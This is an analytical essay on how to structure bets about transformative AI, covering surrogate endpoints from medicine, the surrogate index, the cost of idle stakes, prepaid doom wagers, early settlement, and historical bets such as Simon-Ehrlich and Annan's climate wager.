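The value of information is calculated from one person's beliefs, so it can be high even when two people have no reason to bet. If both give the growth surprise a 10% chance, no odds would let both expect to profit, however much either would learn from the answer.

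The reverse problem is probably more common, because people enjoy bets they can settle soon. Suppose the optimist gives transformative AI a 50% chance and the sceptic gives it 5%, and they bet on whether a model will reach a certain mark in a law exam next year. The optimist thinks this is 80% likely and the sceptic 40%. They bet at an implied probability of 60%, and each expects to gain $20 on a pot of $100.

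But the optimist thinks a model that misses the mark next year will reach it the year after, so a failure wouldn't lower his probability. The sceptic thinks law exams have nothing to do with whether firms will reorganise themselves around AI, so he wouldn't raise his probability after a pass. For each of them, *p*₁ and *p*₀ both equal *p*. One of them pays the other, and their probabilities stay at 50% and 5%. This may be part of why AI systems have beaten some well-known tests early without settling arguments about the economy.

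Two people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. If AI companies double their spending on data centres, the optimist may infer that insiders expect large returns, while the sceptic may infer that a bubble is about to burst and delay transformative AI. Both would learn something from the result, and they would disagree more than before.

It therefore helps if the two sides agree beforehand on *s* and *b*, the chances of the result in the with-AI and no-AI cases. Suppose they agree on 80% and 10%. The optimist then gives the result a 45% chance and the sceptic 13.5%, so they can easily find odds that both consider favourable. If the result occurs, the optimist moves from 50% to 89% and the sceptic from 5% to 30%. If it doesn't, they move to 18% and 1%.

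Even here, a success widens the gap between the sceptic and the optimist from 45 percentage points to 59, because the optimist's probability rises by more points. The sceptic's probability still rises sixfold. A second success of the same strength, independent of the first within each case, would raise the sceptic's probability to 77% and the optimist's to 98%.

McCaslin and colleagues use "the value of discrimination" to measure how much an answer should shrink the disagreement between two people. They define disagreement by how much each person's forecasting score would improve if they adopted the other's probability and the other were right. The measure can be negative, but in the example it is positive, at a little over a third of the starting disagreement, because the failure that would bring the two people closer is also the more likely result.

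Some pairs will struggle to find any endpoint that both consider important. Molly points out that people who disagree often divide up the subject differently. One person may treat two questions as nearly the same, while the other thinks both are critical. Molly suggests that each person forecast the questions on the other's list, which at least shows where they disagree.

### What medicine learned about early endpoints

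A medical trial that waits for enough patients to die can take many years. Researchers often measure something sooner in place of survival, such as tumour size or blood pressure. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate endpoint.

It is tempting to accept any early measure that correlates with the final outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for much more. By his definition, a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. He turned this into a condition that researchers can check:

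λ(*t* | *S*, *x*) = λ(*t* | *S*)

Here λ is the rate at which patients die at time *t*, *S* is the record of the surrogate up to that time, and *x* is the treatment. Once a doctor knows how a patient's surrogate has developed, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of death. The surrogate must also predict death, and Prentice excludes cases where a treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel out and leave the average risk the same.

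The condition fails if the treatment can affect survival other than through the surrogate, so a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death, and the trial tested whether suppressing those beats with existing drugs saved lives. It enrolled 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026). The researchers included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress,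 so the treatment worked as measured by the surrogate.

NEJM Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs because of the deaths, and could not explain the mechanism in their final report. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias in such patients doesn't improve survival and can increase mortality.

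The extra beats were still a warning sign in untreated patients, but it didn't follow that removing them would remove the danger. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* finds this pattern fairly often in medicine, and quotes the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, who wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Patients who do well on an early measure usually live longer, but treatments that improve the measure are less reliable at lengthening lives.

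Prentice's condition is stricter than most bettors need. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard even in medicine. An early result counts as evidence if *s* and *b* differ and the two sides know roughly by how much. A correlate can provide this evidence as long as nobody interferes with it. But if the loser of the early bet must concede the whole argument about transformative AI, the endpoint has to come close to satisfying Prentice's condition.

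### Combining several early outcomes

A single early measure rarely captures every way a treatment can affect the final outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction, using two datasets. The first comes from an experiment and records who was treated and everyone's early outcomes, but not their final outcomes. The second is older and records early and final outcomes, but not who was treated. Researchers use the older data to estimate how the early outcomes together predict the final one, then use that relationship to predict final outcomes for the treated and untreated people in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

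They tried it on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which was already known to have raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside the long-run Riverside results and learned the prediction formula from 13,725 people in three other parts of the state. Using only the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare receipt, the index estimated an increase of 6.1 points.

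Averaging the programme's effect on employment over those six quarters gives 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the effect faded. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points, well below the true figure, so even a good method needs enough early outcomes.

The result depends on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means nothing else explains the difference between the treated and untreated groups, as random assignment ensures. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of early outcomes. Comparability means the early outcomes predict the final one in the same way in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues prove that the data the method normally uses cannot test these assumptions jointly. They could check surrogacy and comparability in Riverside only because they also had the long-run results. If surrogacy fails and the final outcome has no upper or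 lower limit, the early data can't rule out a long-run effect of any size.

Unobserved factors that influence both the early and the final outcomes are a particular danger. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that they can make surrogacy fail even when the whole effect of a treatment passes through the early outcomes. The estimate may even have the wrong sign. For example, a change to a website might increase early use but drive people away later. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

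In practice such reversals seem uncommon, at least online. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most from companies that constantly test changes to their products. Participants largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook removed some of its quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

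This is encouraging for early endpoints in general, but much less so for AI. Although the companies in the workshop can run more than 10,000 experiments a year, Sigerson and colleagues found that few have enough long-run experiments to learn good surrogates from. Participants also warned that the early version of a measure can be a poor guide when a company launches something radically new or when the final outcome is a rare, one-time event, and both conditions apply to transformative AI.

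All three of the surrogate index's assumptions fail for transformative AI. Nobody has randomly given AI to some economies and withheld it from others, so an investment boom could raise test scores and growth together without one causing the other. Surrogacy fails if AI can change the economy by a route that the chosen endpoints miss, or if permits and politics block the route that the endpoints measure. Comparability fails most completely, because it needs past cases with both the early results and the final outcome observed, and there are none. The method also requires the new early outcomes to fall within the range of the old ones, and no earlier period had AI systems as capable as today's.

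A bettor could use the history of electricity or computers instead, but the answer would then depend mostly on which comparison they chose. The two sides have to set *s* and *b* by judgement.

Forecasters can still follow the advice to use several early outcomes, provided they don't count the same evidence twice. Suppose two endpoints each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent of each other both when the long-run claim is true and when it is false, seeing both takes a forecaster from 20% to 69%. If they always happen together, the second adds nothing, and the forecaster should stop at 43%. For example, revenue at AI companies and spending on AI chips are probably much closer to always happening together, since one company's spending is another's revenue.

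### When a failure matters more than a success

Some endpoints are nearly necessary for transformative AI, but reaching them is only weak evidence that it is coming. For example, a forecaster might think AI systems will be able to run month-long business projects without human help by 2032 in 98% of cases where transformative AI arrives and 70% of cases where it doesn't. The table compares this endpoint with the two earlier ones, again for someone who starts with a 20% probability of transformative AI.

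| Endpoint | With-AI case (*s*) | No-AI case (*b*) | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth surprise | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% | 0.064 bits |
| Routine test | 94.5% | 89% | 21% | 11% | 0.005 bits |
| Necessary step | 98% | 70% | 26% | 2% | 0.068 bits |

The necessary step is about as informative as the growth surprise, but nearly all of the change in belief comes if the step fails. An optimist who wins a bet on it has shown very little, but if he loses, he has to give up most of his case. The positions are reversed for the growth surprise, where the sceptic can win every year but strengthens his case only a little each time.

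The necessary step also shows that a likely result can be informative. How informative it is depends on how much rarer a failure would be with AI than without it, and for the routine test a failure would be only half as common. A bet on the necessary step still needs to be priced carefully, because the optimist at 50% and the sceptic at 5% would give the step an 84% and a 71% chance, only 13 points apart.

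Bettors can combine endpoints to make them less lopsided. McCaslin and colleagues found that their experts often joined conditions with "and", which can turn several weak signals into a stronger one. Joining conditions with "or" suits strong signals that are each too rare. If another surprise has the same probabilities as the growth surprise, and the two are independent within each case, a bet that at least one happens is worth 0.11 bits. The combined endpoint is 18% likely, and its failure lowers the forecaster's belief to 12% instead of 16%.

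### When people aim at the measure

CAST's surrogate failed once doctors acted on it directly, and the same can happen to an AI endpoint once companies want to reach it. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising, where a researcher might use clicks as a surrogate for sales because clicks on an informative advertisement are correlated with purchases. An advertisement designed only to attract clicks can then get many of them without increasing sales. They make the same point about schools teaching to the test, and recommend using several measures because it is harder to raise all of them without improving the outcome they represent.

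Suppose the probability of an AI passing a hard test is at first the same as that of the growth surprise, 30% with transformative AI and 5% without. Companies then start training their models specifically for the test, and the probabilities rise to 50% and 40%. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.25, and the value of information falls from 0.064 bits to 0.005. The test is now a routine one, although its name and questions haven't changed. A large prize or a well-publicised wager could be enough to prompt companies to train for it.

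A target can also hold a measure still. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the exchange of data and published his company's figures. But he objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't cover.

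Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates the size of the problem in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast as they did among the best open-weight models overall (likely range 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' models. If a similar figure does, a bet on pretraining loss under such a limit would show no progress while the models kept improving.

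### Choosing an endpoint

The steps below draw partly on the interviews and question-writing in *Conditional Trees*, whose questions did well against popular ones from forecasting sites.

1. Each side writes down the long-run question, its deadline and a probability, without seeing the other's.

2. Each side lists early results that would change its mind. McCaslin and colleagues asked for events with at least a 10% chance and found that people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely ones. It helps to ask for duller results too, including failures.

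3. They strike out anything that overlaps with the long-run question. As Molly notes, "transformative AI arrives and something else happens" is bound to look informative, but it would be no easier to settle.

4. For each remaining candidate, both sides estimate *s* and *b* and work out *q*, *p*₁ and *p*₀. If someone supplies the last three directly, they should check them against *p*. Molly describes an expert who starts at 10% and finds that the separate answers imply 13%. A mismatch like this is a reason to think again about the long-run forecast and not simply an arithmetic error.

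5. They calculate the value of information for each side and compare their values of *q*. A candidate is worth betting on if both sides would learn something and their values of *q* are far enough apart to leave room for odds. If *q* differs mainly because their values of *b* differ, they are about to bet on the background trend.

6. They try to break the resolution criterion. Each side describes a way for the endpoint to happen without AI mattering much, and a way for AI to matter a great deal without the endpoint happening. They also ask who would gain from hitting the measure deliberately. Moving the threshold, or adding a second measure with "and" or "or", may fix what they find.

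7. Before agreeing on stakes, each side signs a statement of what it will believe after either result. If the optimist's two numbers are 50% and 50%, they should go back to the list.

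## What the stakes are worth, and how a long wager can be settled early

A bet on a good question, at odds between the two bettors' probabilities, can still be a bad deal. Money tied up in the bet can't earn a return elsewhere, and a dollar may be worth much more in one outcome than in the other.

### Money that sits idle

In the five-year bet on a doubling of the share index, the optimist puts $31.72 into a $100 pot and expects to gain $12.14. If the pot earns nothing, he also gives up what his stake would have earned elsewhere. At 7% a year, $31.72 grows by $12.77 in five years, so he would do slightly better to leave it in an index fund. The sceptic gives up much more, because his $68.28 would have grown by $27.49, and he expects to gain only $12.15 from the bet.

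Over ten years, $1,000 in the fund becomes $1,967. Someone who stakes it at even odds collects $2,000 if he wins, so he has to be more than 98% sure of winning for the bet to beat the fund on average.

Let *G* be the growth of the alternative investment divided by the growth of the stakes. A bettor beats the alternative only if his chance of winning exceeds his implied probability multiplied by *G*. Adding this condition for both sides shows that their probabilities for the criterion must differ by more than *G* − 1. If the stakes earn nothing and the alternative earns 7% a year, the required gap is 40 percentage points for a five-year bet and 97 points for a ten-year one. The optimist and the sceptic are 24 points apart, so their bet could run for only a little over three years. If the stakes earned 4% a year, the required gap at five years would fall to 15 points and the bet would be worth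 making. The comparison also depends on what each person would otherwise do with the money, since someone who keeps savings in a bank account gives up much less.

This problem is severe at Long Bets, a website run by the Long Now Foundation for wagers of at least two years. Both sides donate equal stakes at the start. At the end, the winner's chosen charity receives the stakes and half of the investment returns, and the foundation keeps the other half. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), Jeff Kaufman calculates that if two people each stake $200 for 30 years, with a 4% return after 2% inflation, the foundation ends up with 41% of the money.

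Suppose the stakes grow at 3% a year after the foundation's share, while an index fund earns 7%. A donor who could instead invest the money and give it away later needs a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet, 60% for five years and 73% for ten. After a little over 18 years, even a certain win leaves the charity with less than investing in the index fund would have. In the site's best-known bet, Warren Buffett wagered that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds. He and his opponent avoided much of the lost growth by putting their stakes into Treasury bonds and later into shares of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

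Idle money also distorts prices on prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. For months, traders on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. Read as a probability, that price implied a 4% chance of his return. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, attribute much of this kind of discount to the wait for payment. They estimate that traders require a return of roughly 3% to 7% a year to hold contracts that are almost certain to pay. At 5% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in five years would sell for 78 cents, which would seem to imply a 22% chance that it would not pay.

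Polymarket and its main competitor, Kalshi, now pay interest on some or all open positions. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested the idea by having language models trade on events whose true probability the experimenter knew. When the wait rose from four days to two years, prices were only 0.72 percentage points further from the true probability, but the models put just 17% of their wealth into the market, down from 75%. Paying interest raised that to 62%. If people behave similarly, stakes that earn no interest mostly prevent long-term bets, and have less effect on the odds of the bets that are made.

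### Dollars, consumer prices or shares

Two people who trust each other can leave their money invested and promise to pay at the end. Kaufman does this for most of his long bets and confirms the terms by email. The parties still have to choose a unit for the payment. If inflation is 3% a year, $1,000 paid in ten years will buy what $744 buys today, so a fixed dollar sum loses value no matter who wins. Linking the payment to consumer prices keeps its purchasing power but leaves out investment growth.

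When stakes are paid in index shares, the payout includes the market's growth. If the parties don't trust each other, they can put the shares in a joint account and still earn the market's return. Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* similarly recommends that prediction market operators invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio.

However, AI may affect the value of the shares. The table shows what a payment worth $1,000 today would be worth on average after five years, using the assumptions of the earlier five-year share bet and 3% inflation in both cases. The last column gives the highest implied probability at which someone who believes transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving should bet that it will.

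| Payment agreed today | No-AI case | With-AI case | Break-even implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 20% |
| $1,000, linked to consumer prices | $1,159 | $1,159 | 20% |
| $1,000 of index shares | $1,513 | $3,178 | 34% |

An optimist who wins shares receives them when they are worth 2.1 times as much as the shares he hands over when he loses. If *p* is his probability of winning, *M*₁ the average share price when he wins and *M*₀ the average when he loses, he breaks even at an implied probability of

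*pM*₁ / (*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀)

If an optimist at 50% and a sceptic at 5% bet at the midpoint, 27.5%, with a pot of $100 in cash, each expects to gain $22.50. If the pot instead holds 100 shares that cost $1 each at the start, the optimist expects to gain $94 and the sceptic $28. Both expect to gain more than with cash, but at the cash bet's odds most of the benefit goes to the optimist. To divide the expected gain equally, they would have to raise the implied probability to 44%.

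The same correction applies to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias. He would split an index fund into two assets. One becomes the fund if machines suddenly take most jobs by a given date, and the other becomes the fund if they don't. Nobody can default, because one of the two always turns into the whole fund. Hanson suggests reading the probability of mass job loss from the price of the first asset divided by the price of the fund. On the figures in the table, traders who put that probability at 20% would push the ratio to 34%. A commenter on *JanPro's Shortform* raised the same problem with prediction markets that use an index fund as their currency.

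### When the winner has less use for the money

Counting dollars may overstate what the optimist gains, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. Suppose a dollar's usefulness to him is inversely proportional to his wealth, and he keeps all his savings in the index. When shares are worth 2.1 times as much, each dollar is 1/2.1 as useful to him, so the two effects cancel. His break-even price for a bet in shares is then 20%. For a bet in fixed dollars, it falls to 11%.

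If a bettor gives himself a probability *p* of winning, and a dollar is *u* times as useful to him when he wins as when he loses, his break-even price per dollar of payout is *pu*/(*pu* + 1 − *p*). An optimist who gives transformative AI a 50% chance but expects money to be a tenth as useful afterwards shouldn't pay more than about 9 cents per dollar. An onlooker who saw him refuse to pay 15 cents would badly underestimate his forecast.

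A catastrophe, like great wealth, can reduce the value of a bet's winnings. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI's effects by the end of 2044 are dramatic in either direction. The money may be least useful in those outcomes, because people would be either very rich or unable to spend it.

In *How can I bet on short timelines?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the world would pass a "point of no return" by 2030. He wanted money only to influence what happened before then, so no odds could make a later payment attractive. A commenter on his follow-up post, *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, suggested staking a percentage of each person's final wealth, which would adjust for everyone becoming richer. Kokotajlo answered that he cared little about his influence after the point of no return. His own suggestions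 included a labour swap in which someone with longer timelines would spend a share of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he would then do the same for them.

### Paying the pessimist first

In a prepaid bet, the sceptic pays at the start, and the person who expects transformative AI or disaster repays a larger sum if it doesn't happen. This gives the person who expects the event the money while it is still useful. Writing for Econlib in 2012, Garett Jones called this an "uninsurance policy".

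Caplan describes in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* how he paid Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, $100 in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking about on the Earth's surface. Vasco Grilo made a larger bet of the same form, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028.

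To find the break-even repayment, suppose the sceptic pays *X* and the other side promises to repay *R*, both in today's money. Let *G* now be the factor by which the investment the sceptic gives up would have grown after inflation, and *d* the chance that the other side pays if the world survives. If the world ends, the sceptic would have lost the investment anyway, so he only has to compare the outcomes in which the world survives. He gains on average if *dR* is more than *GX*, so his break-even repayment is *GX*/*d*.

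Grilo assumed a 5% real return over 3.67 years, which makes *G* 1.20. Colbourn had promised to repay twice the original sum, so Grilo needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%.

The sceptic's own probability of extinction doesn't appear in this calculation, so Caplan called his wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. He said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

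The pessimist's probability does matter, because he repays only if the world survives. If he puts the chance of extinction at *e*, he gains when (1 − *e*)*R* is less than *GX*. With a 5% return, doubling the money over 13 years favours Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of extinction is above about 6%. The same doubling over less than four years favours Colbourn only if his figure is above 40%. In the discussion below Grilo's post, Colbourn estimated a chance of about 50% that he would not have to repay because of doom. He has since made a second such bet, with $250 paid in 2026 and $500 plus inflation due in 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

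A prepaid bet on transformative AI without extinction needs a larger repayment than a bet on extinction, because the sceptic's investments would survive and might rise sharply. Under the five-year assumptions in the table, a sceptic who gives transformative AI a 5% chance should ask for at least $1.68 for each dollar he pays, compared with $1.51 if extinction were the only alternative to ordinary growth. An optimist who gives it a 50% chance and invests the money in the index could promise up to $4.69. These figures are not adjusted for inflation and assume that the optimist always pays.

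The usual objection is that a pessimist could borrow instead. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* notes that receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years is equivalent to borrowing at 7.18% a year. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a comment on Grilo's post that Colbourn could borrow the same amount and repay about 1.5 times as much after four years, instead of twice as much plus inflation. Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and could only get loans secured on cryptocurrency, at about 10% with no guarantee that the rate would hold. He also wanted to show publicly that he was serious and to get money to PauseAI early.

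Someone who can borrow more cheaply than through a prepaid bet should refuse the bet even if he is almost sure the world will end, so a refusal is limited evidence of what he believes. Caplan turns this argument against believers in AI doom, noting that he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. That is some evidence against the most confident forecasts, but banks rarely lend much without security, and many people who fear catastrophe still think there is a good chance they will have to repay.

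If Colbourn set aside twice the original sum as collateral, he would have less money available than before the bet, and PauseAI would do better if he donated the money himself. Without collateral, the sceptic relies on someone who expects never to have to pay. A house can serve as collateral while the owner lives in it, but Colbourn had heard that a private contract of this kind might not be enforceable. Jones suggested promising $2 for each dollar over about 12 years with collateral, and perhaps $4 without it. Doubling the repayment makes sense if about half of unsecured borrowers would default.

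A written contract offers some protection. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes one in which bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US in return for Colbourn's promise to pay $7,500 plus inflation in two instalments, in July 2026 and January 2028. Each is due only if more than a billion humans are alive at the time. The first instalment reduces the amount at risk and gives the sceptic an early warning if the other side can't or won't pay.

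### Closing the bet before the answer is known

Idle stakes, uncertain returns and the risk of default all become more costly with time, so bettors have good reason to settle early. In 2022 the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, proposed a procedure for people who disagree about a long-run question but can't find a short-run one on which their predictions differ. It works as follows:

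1. The two sides bet on the long-run question at agreed odds and fix a review date, say five years away.
2. On that date, each privately sends their current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at once.
3. Either side may then close the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two reported probabilities has moved from the probability implied by the original odds.
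4. Each side must accept further bets from the other at the probability they reported, or at some agreed function of it, up to an agreed size.
5. If neither closes the bet, they repeat the review every five years until they settle or the answer arrives.

Suppose an optimist at 50% and a sceptic at 5% bet on transformative AI by 2045 at an implied probability of 27.5%, the average of their estimates. The optimist puts $275 into a $1,000 pot and the sceptic puts in $725. Five years later, AI has advanced faster than the sceptic expected. The optimist now reports 60% and the sceptic 20%, so the average has risen 12.5 points to 40%, and the optimist can close the bet with a $125 profit. If both had repeated their original estimates, closing the bet would have returned each side's stake.

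The obligation to accept further bets discourages lying. If the optimist reports 90% instead of 60%, he raises the average to 55% and the payment he receives to $275, a gain of $150. But the sceptic can then make him back AI at 90%. By his real beliefs, he expects to lose 30 cents on every dollar in the new pot, so a new pot of $500 cancels his gain. The limit on further bets therefore has to be at least half the original pot, more than the "non-trivial fraction" that Besiroglu suggested. Half is enough for a lie of any size, because each point of exaggeration moves the average by only half a point. But if the optimist discounts losses 15 years away at 7% a year, the limit has to be about 1.4 times the original pot, which is a good deal of money to require from people who wanted a quick settlement.

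Michael St Jules, a commenter, asked whether each side would have to accept bets in both directions, and Besiroglu agreed. Otherwise, someone could exaggerate in the direction that the further bets didn't penalise. Besiroglu later clarified that only the original opponent could demand such bets, since having to take them from anyone would turn each bettor into a public bookmaker.

Another commenter, Dagon, thought any scheme that relied on "true odds" separate from actual wagers would fail. The further bets partly answer this, because they attach money to the reported odds. But Dagon also asked why an opponent who already seems irrational would move closer to the truth before anything had tested the claim. This is harder to answer, because two stubborn people could report 50% and 5% at every review even as the evidence increasingly favored one of them. Dagon preferred to bet on intermediate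 endpoints. That is better when the two sides can find a suitable one, but Besiroglu had proposed the procedure for people who couldn't.

St Jules worried that one side might have to pay the other even though neither had changed its mind. Suppose the optimist had negotiated an implied probability of 10% instead of 27.5%. At the first review, both repeat their original beliefs, so the average is still 27.5% and the sceptic pays $175 on a $1,000 pot. Besiroglu replied that in any bet, the person who gets better odds expects to earn more. St Jules accepted this, but maintained that onlookers could then learn little from the payment about where opinion was heading. When Besiroglu suggested focusing mostly on large bets and on people with good judgement, St Jules asked how anyone could tell that a bet was lopsided if the parties had hidden their real beliefs.

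Starting at the midpoint of the two sides' honest probabilities removes this problem, because the average then moves only if someone changes their report. The parties could get those probabilities by using the intermediary and the compulsory bets on the first day as well as at each review. St Jules suggested leaving out the bettors' opinions and settling the wager by how the odds change at a busy prediction market or on the forecasting site Metaculus. Neither bettor could easily move a forecast with many participants, but a market price would need correcting for the cost of waiting, and the crowd's opinion could still move in the wrong direction.

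## Earlier wagers decided by price cycles and trends

Few bets on transformative AI have ended, so the best evidence on how often background trends decide a wager comes from older bets on other subjects. Some were about metals, temperatures or shares, which have long records that let researchers work out who would have won if the bet had started in a different year.

### Five metals, 1980 to 1990

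The economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich disagreed about whether a growing population would run short of natural resources. Ehrlich expected prices to climb. Simon expected occasional price spikes, but thought people would respond by using less, finding new supplies, recycling and inventing substitutes, until prices ended up lower than before. Simon offered a bet and let Ehrlich choose the raw materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

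The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. HumanProgress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, reports that the basket's real price fell by 36%. The two figures agree if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices had risen by about 58%, so the basket would have had to cost about $1,580 to keep its real value. It cost roughly $1,000, almost the same as in 1980, so without the inflation clause the bet would have ended close to a draw.

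Simon's win persuaded many people that resource scarcity was not a serious problem. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tested this by replaying the bet from every possible starting year, with equal dollar amounts of each of the five metals. They used US Geological Survey prices from 1900 to 2008, adjusted for inflation. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year windows and 59.5% of the 25-year windows. The decade of the actual bet was one of the 15 worst for metal prices in the record.

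The size of the payments also depends heavily on the dates. The contract had no odds, and the loser's payment grew with the price change, so a few very large rises could cost Simon more than many small falls would earn him. Ehrlich's average return across the 99 windows was 12.8%. Kiel and colleagues had found 10.5% in a 2009 draft with data only to 2007. If nothing else in the data changed, the one added window, from 1998 to 2008, must have returned about 240%.

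Ehrlich's 61.6% is not strong evidence that he had the better side of the bet, though. The windows overlap, and 109 years contain only ten or eleven separate decades. If each side had an even chance, one of them would often win six out of ten. The wins also come in runs. In Paul Kedrosky's replay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s and four of those starting in the 1990s. Ehrlich was ahead in all the bets starting in the 2000s, though none had yet run for ten years.

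Resources did not run out in the twentieth century, so the 38.4% is a rough estimate of how often the real price falls over a decade if Simon is right about the long run. If the price would fall in 20% of decades were Ehrlich right, Simon's win has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and should raise an undecided onlooker's confidence in Simon's view from 50% to 66%. The win is some evidence for his view, but much weaker evidence than people usually assume.

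HumanProgress defends Simon using a different measure, the price of the metals divided by blue-collar workers' hourly pay, which shows how long someone would have to work to buy them. With data extended to 2019, Simon wins 54.2% of the windows on this measure. It is a reasonable way to measure abundance, but it favors Simon because pay tends to rise faster than consumer prices. Between 1900 and 2019, the basket's price rose about 30-fold and blue-collar pay about 236-fold. To win on this measure, Ehrlich would have needed metal prices to rise faster than wages, which the bet he signed did not require.

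The contract also had a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on a given day in September 1990. American troops were already in the Gulf by then, but the fighting did not begin until the following January. When HumanProgress removes the war years from its replay, Simon's share of wins rises from 54.2% to 69.9%. Wars probably push metal prices up, so a clause that looks neutral would have cancelled many bets that Ehrlich would otherwise have won.

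In *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, Lawn (2010) raises the more basic objection that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how scarce they are overall. If so, even testing the bet over a century of windows could not settle whether resources as a whole are becoming scarcer.

Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon 15 new bets, including one that the atmosphere would contain more carbon dioxide in 2004 than in 1994. Simon refused, comparing the bets to betting on the condition of the track instead of the athletes' performances. He would have lost 11 of the 15. But several depended only on whether a well-established trend would continue, and Simon's own theory predicted some of the trends. For instance, he expected cropland per person to shrink because farming was becoming more efficient.

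### Two bets on a warming planet

In 2005 the climate modeller James Annan bet two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, $10,000 that the world would get warmer. They agreed to compare the average global temperature from 2012 to 2017 with the average from 1998 to 2003, using data from the US National Climatic Data Center, according to DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017).

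Annan won easily. The early period was 0.30°C above the 1971 to 2000 average and the late period was 0.55°C above it, according to the yearly figures in *Climate bets* (2018). He would also have won in 35 of the 36 possible comparisons between a single early year and a single late year. He won even though the early period included 1998, which was unusually warm because of El Niño, a recurring warming of the Pacific.

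A background trend also decided this bet, but here the two sides disagreed about the trend itself. The physicists expected cooling, so continued warming counted directly against them. The bet would have been much less useful against someone who expected warming at half the usual forecast rate, because that person would also have backed Annan.

Annan has never received his winnings. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, reported that the physicists neither paid nor answered emails in the two years after the result. Other sceptics had refused to bet. The physicist Richard Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1, according to E&E News' *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*. At those odds, a bet on cooling breaks even if the chance of cooling is about 2%, although someone haggling may ask for better odds than he needs.

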